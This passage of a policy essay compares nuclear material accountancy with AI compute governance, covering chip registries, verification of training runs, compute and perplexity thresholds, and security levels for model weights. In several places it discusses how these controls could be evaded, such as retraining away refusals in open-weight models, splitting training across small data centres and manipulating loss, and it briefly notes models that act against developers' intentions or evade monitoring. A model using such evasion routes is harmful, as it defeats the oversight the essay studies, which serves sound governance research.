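INFCE's distinction applies to both. A smuggler has to resell working chips, so the risk that they will shut down lowers their value. A government with its own data centre can keep the chips for years and have skilled engineers work on them. Hendrycks and colleagues also kept licences, visits and cameras in their plan, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* kept physical audits.

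Baker's tamper-evident chip log is the clearest case for keeping inspectors, because someone has to look for signs of tampering. In that respect the log is more like the IAEA's seals than like uranium-232, which emits gamma rays whether or not anyone checks.

Chip controls could lose their effect even if no one could defeat them, because they cover only the chips that have them. The rapid turnover of chips that Belfield describes would help controlled chips replace uncontrolled ones, but manufacturers would have to get the controls right again in every generation, and governments would have to keep requiring them. The controls would also still depend on states' consent, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicted an AI agency would, because a state that rejects them can try to make or buy chips without them.

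Rivals have cooperated on nuclear barriers of this kind before. Klyman and Piliero, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), recall that Americans and Soviets shared expertise on restricting access to nuclear weapons, and suggest that adversaries could share technology for making AI safer. Each superpower wanted to keep unauthorised people away from its own weapons, but an owner has much less reason to maintain a barrier against itself.

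Safeguards trained into a model are weaker against anyone who holds its weights. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting the same weights that store its other abilities. If they publish the weights, other people can adjust them again, which is why Klyman and Piliero thought such restrictions were cheap to remove. For the most dangerous models, Hendrycks and colleagues preferred an agreement not to release the weights.

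Safeguards trained into an AI model are a weaker barrier than the dilution of nuclear fuel. Reversing the dilution takes an expensive industrial plant, which inspectors can look for. Retraining a published model takes far less equipment and can leave nothing for an inspector to find. The Manhattan Project scientists thought that dilution might add a delay of a year or more if inspectors could rule out hidden plants. An open-weight model's refusals may add very little delay, although they can still stop people who lack the skill or interest to retrain it.

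Refusals are more useful when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only access. Users then cannot retrain the model, and the company can watch for misuse and change the safeguards. This resembles the fuel schemes of the 1970s, in which many countries used the product while a few guarded sites kept the sensitive part. Neither arrangement protects against the people who run the sites.

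### Was uranium-235 a lucky accident?

*Governability-By-Design* (C.K., 2025), a pseudonymous essay, asks whether people can steer a technology towards forms that are easier to govern. Its main example is uranium-235. Power reactors usually run on uranium containing about 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium usually contains more than 90%. Inspectors can measure this difference, which separates civilian from military use fairly clearly. C.K. calls this a "happy accident" and imagines worlds without it, including one where most natural uranium is uranium-235 and one where reactors favour thorium. In those worlds, the line between civilian and military use would be blurrier, verification would need to be more intrusive, and more countries might have the bomb.

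The argument is convincing for the first of these worlds. If most natural uranium were uranium-235, a country could make a bomb from mined uranium without enriching it, and inspectors would have to guard the ore.

The thorium world is more like ours than C.K. suggests. Thorium needs another material to start a chain reaction, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* noted that uranium was the only natural material that could do this. It concluded that absolute control of uranium would therefore adequately safeguard raw materials, though it expressed concern about leaks. Engineers in a thorium world could also have created a measurable line by diluting uranium-233, as the 1970s proposals intended. Separated uranium-233 would still have been a problem, as separated plutonium is in our world.

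Plutonium is the biggest problem for the claim of luck. Ordinary uranium reactors breed it, and the Manhattan Project made bombs from it as well as from uranium-235. C.K. considers plutonium much harder to use in a weapon. Yet GAO listed a plutonium reactor with a reprocessing plant alongside enrichment as the two basic routes for a state building its own facilities. The convenient gap between 5% and 90% enrichment doesn't help inspectors on the plutonium route, so the IAEA has to count the material, as it does with uranium-233.

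Some of what looks like luck was also the result of policy. A Department of Energy study that Hanrahan quotes found that running ordinary reactors on low-enriched uranium and storing the used fuel involves no directly weapons-usable material at any stage. That option was physically possible, but governments had to choose it over reprocessing, and several chose to reprocess.

C.K. also thinks it unlikely that the Manhattan Project's members foresaw how useful uranium's properties would be for governance. That may be true of their wartime choices, which they made to get a bomb quickly. But by April 1946, a dozen of them were explaining publicly that a material's explosive and peaceful uses depend on partly different properties, and that this difference makes denaturing possible.

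C.K. acknowledges in the essay not knowing whether uranium's properties prevented a nuclear war, and grants that governments might have found a way to control whatever fuel they had. It is also hard to predict which properties will help. Satellites can spot enrichment plants, but nobody choosing a bomb material during the Second World War could have taken that into account.

C.K. points to two fortunate features of AI. The best models have needed so much computing power that only a few companies build them, and models that reason in ordinary language let people read some of the steps. Both features could change, unlike the make-up of natural uranium. More efficient algorithms could let more companies build the best models, and developers could train models whose reasoning is harder to follow. Someone would have to keep choosing to preserve these features, possibly at a commercial cost.

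Flibe Energy's changes to its thorium reactor design are a small example of designing for governability. They were meant to make accounting easier, so they would help inspectors without replacing them.

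## Whether chips and training runs can be counted like nuclear material

Material accountancy works for uranium-233 because the material cannot simply vanish, and a kilogram of it will be as useful to a bomb maker next year as it is today. An inspector of AI training could count the chips, count the operations they perform, or measure the capability of the finished model. Chips are the most like nuclear material. Governments worry about capability, but it is the hardest of the three to measure, so most proposed rules use training compute, the number of operations, instead.

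### Counting chips

Chips can be counted one by one, like fuel assemblies in an ordinary reactor, so if one of the 10,000 chips on a data centre's list is missing, measurement error cannot explain it. Baker would have inspectors match chips to serial numbers, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that this also confirms the owner has not secretly resold them. In a material balance for chips, Krawec's hardware list would supply the closing stock, and a registry of sales would supply the receipts and shipments.

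A registry of the most advanced chips is practical because so few companies make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory because secret data centres may be hard to find. They think governments could begin immediately with simple methods. Inspectors would count the chips in data centres and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Chips that report their own location would make some inspections unnecessary, but manufacturers would probably have to protect them better against tampering first.

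The initial stock of chips is harder to establish. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Shavit warned that many lacked the security features his plan needs and that governments might not be able to find some of them. He expected these chips to matter less as newer ones became faster. Uranium-233 does not become obsolete like this, so an AI registry could recover from an incomplete first count more easily than the American uranium accounts did.

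Smuggling creates a similar problem with new chips. A registry can show that a buyer no longer has its chips, but not where they went. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests searching customs data for imports far beyond what a region's declared data centres need, and having banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Customs data are probably better at exposing suspicious legal trade than undeclared goods. The United States already checks some buyers of its exported weapons before and after shipment, under its Blue Lantern programme.

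Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part in inspections. But the controls also create demand for smuggled chips and, as Horowitz and Kahn argued, give Chinese companies a reason to develop substitutes. Chips from a new supplier outside the agreement would not be on the registry. How much this matters depends on how many unregistered chips someone would need for a forbidden training run.

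### The arithmetic of a training run

The number of operations in a training run follows from four figures:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed used × time**

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the speed Shavit uses for Nvidia's H100. The chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so they average 40% of their peak speed. The run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

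An inspector who knew the number of chips and the dates, but not how heavily the chips were used, could calculate only the maximum number of operations, which is about 8 × 10²⁵ at full speed. The inspector could therefore rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations at that site during those 90 days, but not a run of 10²⁵.

The same formula gives the number of missing chips that would matter. With the same chips and the same 40% use, the numbers are:

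| Training compute | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Chips needed for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 790 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 7,900 |

The IAEA's significant quantity of uranium-233 is 8 kg, regardless of how long someone holds it. A significant quantity of chips would have to specify a length of time, because 790 chips can do in a year what 3,200 do in three months. The number of chips would also have to fall with each new generation of hardware. If chips became three times as fast, a third as many would be enough.

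Operations are harder to count than chips because they leave no material to weigh. A chip used for a forbidden training run last month looks the same as one that sat idle.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way around this called compute accounting, in which the data centre's operator reports how its chips' time was used. The 10,000 chips in the example provide 900,000 chip-days over 90 days. At 40% use, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 290,000 chip-days. If the operator can prove how it used 620,000 of the 900,000 chip-days, the remaining 280,000 are too few for a violation. This is a material balance with chip time in place of uranium, and it can tolerate quite a large unexplained remainder. It is difficult to prove what the chips were doing during the declared time.

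### A record that an inspector could check

Shavit's 2023 proposal is an attempt to solve that problem without making companies reveal their models or data. It has four steps.

1. **The chip keeps a log.** During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, software built into the chip briefly stops it and saves a copy of those weights in the owner's storage. The software also calculates a short fingerprint of the copy, called a hash, and records it where the owner cannot change it. In practice only the original weights will produce that hash, but nobody can work out the weights from it. The timing has to be random because the owner could otherwise swap in false weights just before each copy.

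2. **The developer keeps a training transcript.** This is a record of the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. For each hash in a chip's log, the developer has to supply the matching transcript.

3. **The two sides test the transcript.** They check that training according to the transcript would have produced the logged weights. If it would, the inspector can use it to determine how much compute the run used and whether it broke any other rule, such as a ban on certain training data.

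4. **Inspectors examine a random sample of chips.** They check the serial number, the log and any signs of tampering. An owner who does not want inspectors in its data centre could send the chips to a neutral site. A registry ensures that the sample is drawn from all the owner's chips.

The number of inspections comes from almost the same formula as Baker's. For a training run that lasts a year, it is

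**inspections per year = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)**

Here *p* is the desired chance of catching the run, and *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of it. To find *q*, Shavit multiplies the share of chips that took part in the run by the chance that a participating chip has logged its weights at least once since the last round of inspections. If chips log their weights every ten days on average and inspections are monthly, that second chance is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%.

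Take a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Shavit cautiously assumes that the chips work at full speed, so a year-long run needs only about 4,000 of them. If the owner has 100,000 chips, 4% took part and *q* is 3.8%. About 60 inspections a year then give a 90% chance of catching the run, the same chance the IAEA used for a "high" level of assurance. Smaller runs take far more inspections:

| Size of forbidden run | Inspections a year, owner with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips worldwide |
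|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations | 60 | 6,020 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations | 771 | 77,200 |
| 3.1 × 10²³ operations (GPT-3, a 2020 model) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to detect a training run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, assuming 10 million chips three times as fast as the H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the 232,000 inspections needed annually would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors rises in proportion to both the number of chips and their speed, so the estimate depends on his guess about the future of the industry.

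These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because weights logged during the first half of such a run are still within the rules. Shavit thinks missing a smaller violation would have limited consequences, and a regulator could also set the limit at half the amount it cares about.

Shavit presents the plan as a set of open problems. Repeating the whole training run would take as much computing as the original, and small differences between machines mean the result would not match exactly. The inspector needs a test that takes less computing and that a dishonest developer cannot fool. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell it from training. Until someone finds one, he thinks some chips will have to be exempt, and the guarantee will cover only the chips that the owner lets inspectors monitor, whereas a nuclear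 inspector would be unlikely to accept a material balance that left out some of the tanks.

Some of the technology needed to inspect a rival's training runs already exists. Shavit notes that Nvidia had already used software built into its chips to limit cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia's chips also have a "confidential computing" mode, which Scher and Thiergart say could let two parties run only code they had both approved, without either seeing the other's secrets. But they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a government's hackers. The mode was also designed to protect a customer's data, and much work remains to turn it into a tested inspection system.

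### Ten ways to look for a violation

Wasil and colleagues list ten methods a government could use to discover a forbidden training run or data centre, and sort them by whose cooperation each needs.

| Whose cooperation is needed | Methods |
|---|---|
| Nobody's ("national technical means") | Satellite and aerial images; whistleblowers; energy monitoring; customs data; financial intelligence |
| The inspected country's | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
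| The chip makers' | Chips that report their location; chips that report forbidden uses |

The first five methods have precedents in other fields. The IAEA uses satellite images to plan inspections, and economists have compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth to check whether that growth was exaggerated. In principle, the number of operations a data centre performed could be estimated from its energy use. Wasil and colleagues warn that such estimates may reveal only large violations.

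Most of the ten methods find buildings or chips. The few that can show what a known data centre is doing are whistleblowers, chips that report forbidden uses, and inspections of developers, in which inspectors would interview staff and audit training transcripts. Wasil and colleagues expect that even inspectors visiting a data centre would need chips with activity logs to detect a forbidden run. They say no single method is foolproof and recommend combining several, as the IAEA does, so that one covers the gaps in another.

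Scher and Thiergart estimated how soon the various methods could be ready, assuming that governments were strongly committed and that the cheats were well-resourced states. Their judgements vary a good deal:

- Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff are likely to work and have strong precedents.
- A secure processor attached to each chip could check that the chip was doing its declared work. One version could probably be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.
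- Repeating part of the declared work would need a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets, which they call "a tall order".
- Working out what a chip is doing from its power consumption alone would probably be difficult if the owner wanted to hide it.

They conclude that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if the need arose very soon, although the vast majority of the approaches they describe need years of research first. This is possible because, in their view, physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors would then have to see much more, which is the problem Daley raised about data centres full of commercial and military secrets.

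Distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model, makes all of this harder. Unrestricted developers tend to use a few very large sites, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a developer hiding from inspectors might combine many smaller ones, perhaps with 5,000 chips each. About seven such sites could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if the distance between them didn't slow training. They therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

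One remedy is to limit the connections between chips instead of the chips themselves. During training, chips exchange enormous amounts of data after each adjustment of the weights, whereas a finished model answering questions sends out only text. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The group could still run a finished model for customers but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. Inspectors would check cables and switches, which is closer to checking a seal than to auditing software.

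### A limit that loses its meaning

All these methods depend on choosing the right number of operations to look for. Belfield expected the usual threshold of 10²⁶ to rise, while Baker worried that better algorithms would force it down, and the latest evidence favours Baker.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models advanced the state of the art, and some took far fewer operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of recent progress to better algorithms. He said that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

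In 2024, Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models at roughly 10²⁵ operations. Most of Anthropic's new models were therefore still within ten times that amount after two years of rapid progress. Progress also seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

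The disclosure alarmed some people who had counted on compute limits. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Some plans had assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms because governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. Publishing would not be safe if smaller clusters are enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's largest might still exceed 10²⁶. Anthropic is also only one developer, and it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

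Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would cover more models but make inspection much harder. In Shavit's table, lowering it from 1.3 × 10²⁶ to about 10²⁵ raises the number of inspections roughly thirteenfold. A single site with 5,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about two months at 40% utilization, so a violator would not need distributed training. If algorithms keep improving, 10²⁵ will also become too high.

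A compute threshold would need revising whenever training methods improved, because developers could then reach the same capability with less compute. The IAEA's 8 kg threshold for uranium-233 is more stable, because a better method cannot make a kilogram of the material more fissile. Engineers might learn to build a weapon with less, but they cannot keep reducing the amount year after year.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

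In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a limit based on the model itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The loss is the average of −log(probability of the token that actually came next), and

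**perplexity = e^loss**

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Perplexity rises and falls with loss, so limiting one also limits the other.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. He also published the losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, although competitors could use them to gauge the company's progress.

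The limit appeals to an inspector because better algorithms do not undermine it the way they undermine a compute threshold. If a new method lets a developer reach a given loss with a tenth of the compute, the model still hits the limit at the same loss.

A model's measured perplexity depends on the test text and on how the developer divides text into tokens. OpenAI used its own internal source code for the test, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), so no other company can repeat the measurement. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could fairly easily create a shared set of test texts. That would make perplexity more like the kilogram, which is the same in every laboratory.

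Loss may not measure the right thing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's losses barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Nearly all the progress in that period came after pretraining, so a limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of that progress. Pretraining has improved sharply since GPT-5.3, so a limit set today would restrict OpenAI more than one set in 2023.

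### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One is that it misses what models learn from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared the losses OpenAI had published with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

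| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores. A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses.

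Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. The lack of an upper bound is a serious defect in a safety limit based on loss. The IAEA can largely disregard a few grams of uranium-233 because they are too little for a bomb, but a regulator could not do the same with a model that has a mediocre loss, because later training might have made it very capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily manipulate the measure. A change in training methods can worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker, so developers could avoid the limit with almost no sacrifice, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They expect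 auditors to notice anything so crude, but the auditors would have to read the developer's training code and data. It might sometimes be unclear whether a change was manipulation, since developers have legitimate reasons to try new training objectives.

The third objection is that if only pretraining had a limit, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, citing Anthropic's post, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

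Larsen and colleagues also worry about those unused methods. If a company discovered better algorithms but could not apply them to a larger model, someone might steal them, or the company might leap ahead as soon as the limit ended. They still support the proposal as a starting point, but would add a restriction on algorithmic research. Kaplan's claims deserve some scepticism because he is answering a competitor's plan, but his main evidence is OpenAI's own losses, and researchers outside both companies have found a similar effect.

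In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to measure how quickly models improve when their perplexity stays the same. At the same perplexity, models gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index, while the best open-weight models gained 13.3. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave in the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov considers that far from certain. A real limit might slow progress less, because companies would move their efforts to whatever it did not cover.

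Models that reach a given perplexity also become more capable each year, though more slowly than the field as a whole. Perplexity seems to be a better measure than compute for pretraining, but it has the same weakness when progress comes from outside pretraining.

Kaplan suggests testing the finished model's overall capability, together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what governments fear than a count of chips or operations, but none has a natural unit like the kilogram, and someone would have to design the tests and keep replacing them as models improved. According to Faisal, Kaplan also wants independent auditors to work inside the companies, because the most capable models are often unavailable to outsiders.

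## Whether model weights can be accounted for

Even if inspectors could confirm every training run, they would still have to keep track of the resulting weights. Material accountancy is little help because it detects diversion by finding that material is missing, and copying weights leaves the originals in place.

If someone secretly removes 8 kg of uranium-233 from a store, the next stocktaking will show an inventory difference of about 8 kg. Now suppose an AI company keeps three registered copies of a model's weights, and someone makes a fourth and takes it away. The company's balance is

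**3 copies at the start + 0 received − 0 shipped − 3 copies at the end = 0**

The difference would still be zero if a thousand people had copied the file, and more accurate measurement would not help. The company could check each file's hash, the kind of fingerprint that Shavit's chips would record, but that would detect tampering, not copying. Horowitz and Kahn make the same point about technical knowledge in their AI Frontiers essay, where they say that people can copy and share it indefinitely.

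Seals and cameras also become less useful. Nuclear inspectors who find a broken seal can measure the material again. If a company finds a gap in the log of a server that held weights, no measurement of that server will show whether someone copied them. For weights, seals and surveillance have to replace accounting, not just supplement it.

### Measuring what leaves

A company cannot count the copies of its weights that exist elsewhere, but it can measure and limit the data that leaves its own systems. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes limits on how fast data can leave the company's sensitive systems. Anthropic's model weights take up several terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes), so the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect.

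If a company limited outgoing data to 10 megabytes a second, a two-terabyte file would take about 56 hours to leave, and at one megabyte a second it would take 23 days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. The IAEA sets its timeliness goals by how quickly a state could turn material into a weapon, whereas a company that limits outgoing data is trying to slow the loss so that somebody has time to notice it.

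Experts disagree about how well limits on outgoing data work. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), drew on interviews with 32 specialists in security and AI. Some thought such limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm it.

Even a perfect limit would protect only the weights file. RAND notes that a model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, is so much smaller than the weights that an engineer could memorize it and take it out. In a later report, RAND says that the know-how behind AI progress is far harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people.

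Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic counts an unauthorised attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and they make the new model clearly better at high-risk tasks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary on the company's second risk report. The transcripts are tiny compared with the weights, and they are sent out the same way as the answers customers pay for.

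### Custody, seals and logs

Without a balance to close, the company has to control who can reach the weights and what they can do with them. Many of RAND's recommendations have a rough counterpart in nuclear safeguards and the physical protection that goes with them:

| Nuclear practice | Counterpart for model weights |
|---|---|
| Keep material at a few known sites | Keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems |
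| Limit who may enter | Authorise fewer people and require more than one to approve access |
| Seal containers | Use hardware that restricts how anyone can use the weights and how fast data can leave |
| Record activity with cameras | Log all access, and protect the logs in hardware |
| Report losses | Report incidents and respond rapidly |

The first step is to establish custody of every copy of the weights, because one forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine would defeat the security around all the others. RAND calls keeping the copies together a prerequisite for many other controls. Weights are easier to keep together than algorithms because most employees who use a model never need to read the whole weight file. They can send the model questions through software that does not let them copy the weights.

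The experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to model weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Hendrycks and colleagues consider insiders a harder kind of problem than software flaws, which engineers can fix. A company has to balance security against productivity and also consider that employees might leak a model on principle.

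The closest equivalent to a seal would be a device that stores the weights and uses them to run the model but never releases them. In 2024, RAND recommended developing one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still described what such hardware could do if it existed.

Breach reporting is the part of nuclear practice that carries over most easily to model weights, because it depends on people, not on the properties of the material. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how staff assess an incident, investigate it, and determine whether laws such as California's require a report to the authorities. Companies have not always been open about breaches. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages and obtained information about its technology. The public learned of it only the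 following year, from the New York Times. Reporting a theft does not recover the stolen file, but it gives governments and other companies some time to prepare for its misuse.

### Five levels of security

RAND's study is also the origin of the security levels that companies and their critics now use. Each level describes the attackers that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
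| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL3 has two independent layers of defence, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is in use for customers, and nobody handles them unsupervised. RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

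The IAEA's significant quantities set the size of loss that inspectors must be able to detect. RAND's security levels are judgements about which attackers the defences would stop, and they do not state the chance of noticing if those defences fail. These judgements are least certain for the highest levels, which matter most. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but on the highest levels some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

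### The levels companies have reached

In *Security*, a talk at an AI conference in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about 40 people working towards SL5, stressed that companies do not publish this information and that the estimate was her own.

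Anthropic has since said more than most developers about how well it protects its weights. Its February 2026 report says that ASL-3, its security standard for its most capable models, protects against most criminals, activists and corporate spies. The standard does not cover states that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated insiders", a term that includes anyone with continuing access to the systems that process weights. Since SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, ASL-3 seems to fall somewhat short of it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that no leading developer, including Anthropic, can keep out the most capable state attackers. Anthropic also expects this to get harder, partly because closing the other ways of exploiting a model makes stealing the weights more attractive.

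Other companies' plans are not obviously stronger. In April 2026, Google DeepMind adopted a standard it calls Security Level 2+ for models that could be seriously misused. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes this as RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company accept weaker security if it matches what others apply to similar models. OpenAI's framework lists encryption, approval by several people and detailed logging. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation organisation METR found weight security in 11 of the company policies it compared, so such security is now standard, though its strength varies.

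The most ambitious promise to protect model weights has become conditional. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical blog post, noted that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and judged that it was not on track to do so in time. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone, because developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace. The policy adds that companies bound by credible shared safety rules need not treat each other as threats to their weights. An agreement between rivals could therefore reduce the security each needed, though criminals and states outside the agreement would still be a threat.

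Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, which is mildly encouraging. But the absence of known thefts is weaker evidence of security for weights than for uranium, because a large theft of uranium would eventually show up in the material balance, while a careful copy of weights might never be detected.

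### Models that anyone can download

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights online. Meta still had its own files, so an inventory would have found nothing missing. RAND cites this as a case in which one of the most capable models of its time was "irreversibly leaked". It considers a leak from the French company Mistral arguably another such case. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that leak in January 2024.

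Developers now deliberately publish the weights of far more capable models than those that leaked. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026 (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

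The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. A few observers think the gap has already closed in places. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives its author's opinion that freely available models such as GLM 5.3 are as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Either way, guarding a closed model's weights protects a lead that may last only months. Those months could still provide what Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

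Supporters of open release think it has large benefits and that secrecy achieves less than its defenders suppose. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that organisations want to adapt models to their own needs, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and avoid depending on a supplier that can change its prices or rules. He also argued that many people can examine an open model for faults, and that closing American models would not keep them from China because a determined rival could steal them anyway.

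Others add that openness prevents a different kind of harm. Educated Guesswork (2026), a working draft on AI security policy, argues that open-weight models from trusted providers reduce the risk that people will use malicious ones. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, says that models small enough to run on a person's own device can benefit privacy, and warns that excessive regulation could concentrate power in a few hands. Kembery still asks developers to weigh these benefits against irreversible harms, and does not advocate unlimited release.

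Anthropic says no leading developer could keep out the best state attackers, which strengthens Zuckerberg's argument about theft. But a state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it to itself, whereas publication gives it to everyone, including criminals who could never have stolen it. So the argument answers fears about China better than fears about terrorists.

Accounting for a model's weights ends once they are published. RAND says that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, and that developers should decide whether to publish by asking whether the risks justify controlling access. Google's framework allows a model to be released openly even if it has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, provided the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

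### Keeping the weights and selling access

The usual alternative is to keep the weights and answer customers' questions over the internet, an arrangement that resembles the guarded fuel centres of the 1970s. In *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI told VentureBeat that it provides its most capable models this way so that the weights "remain controlled".

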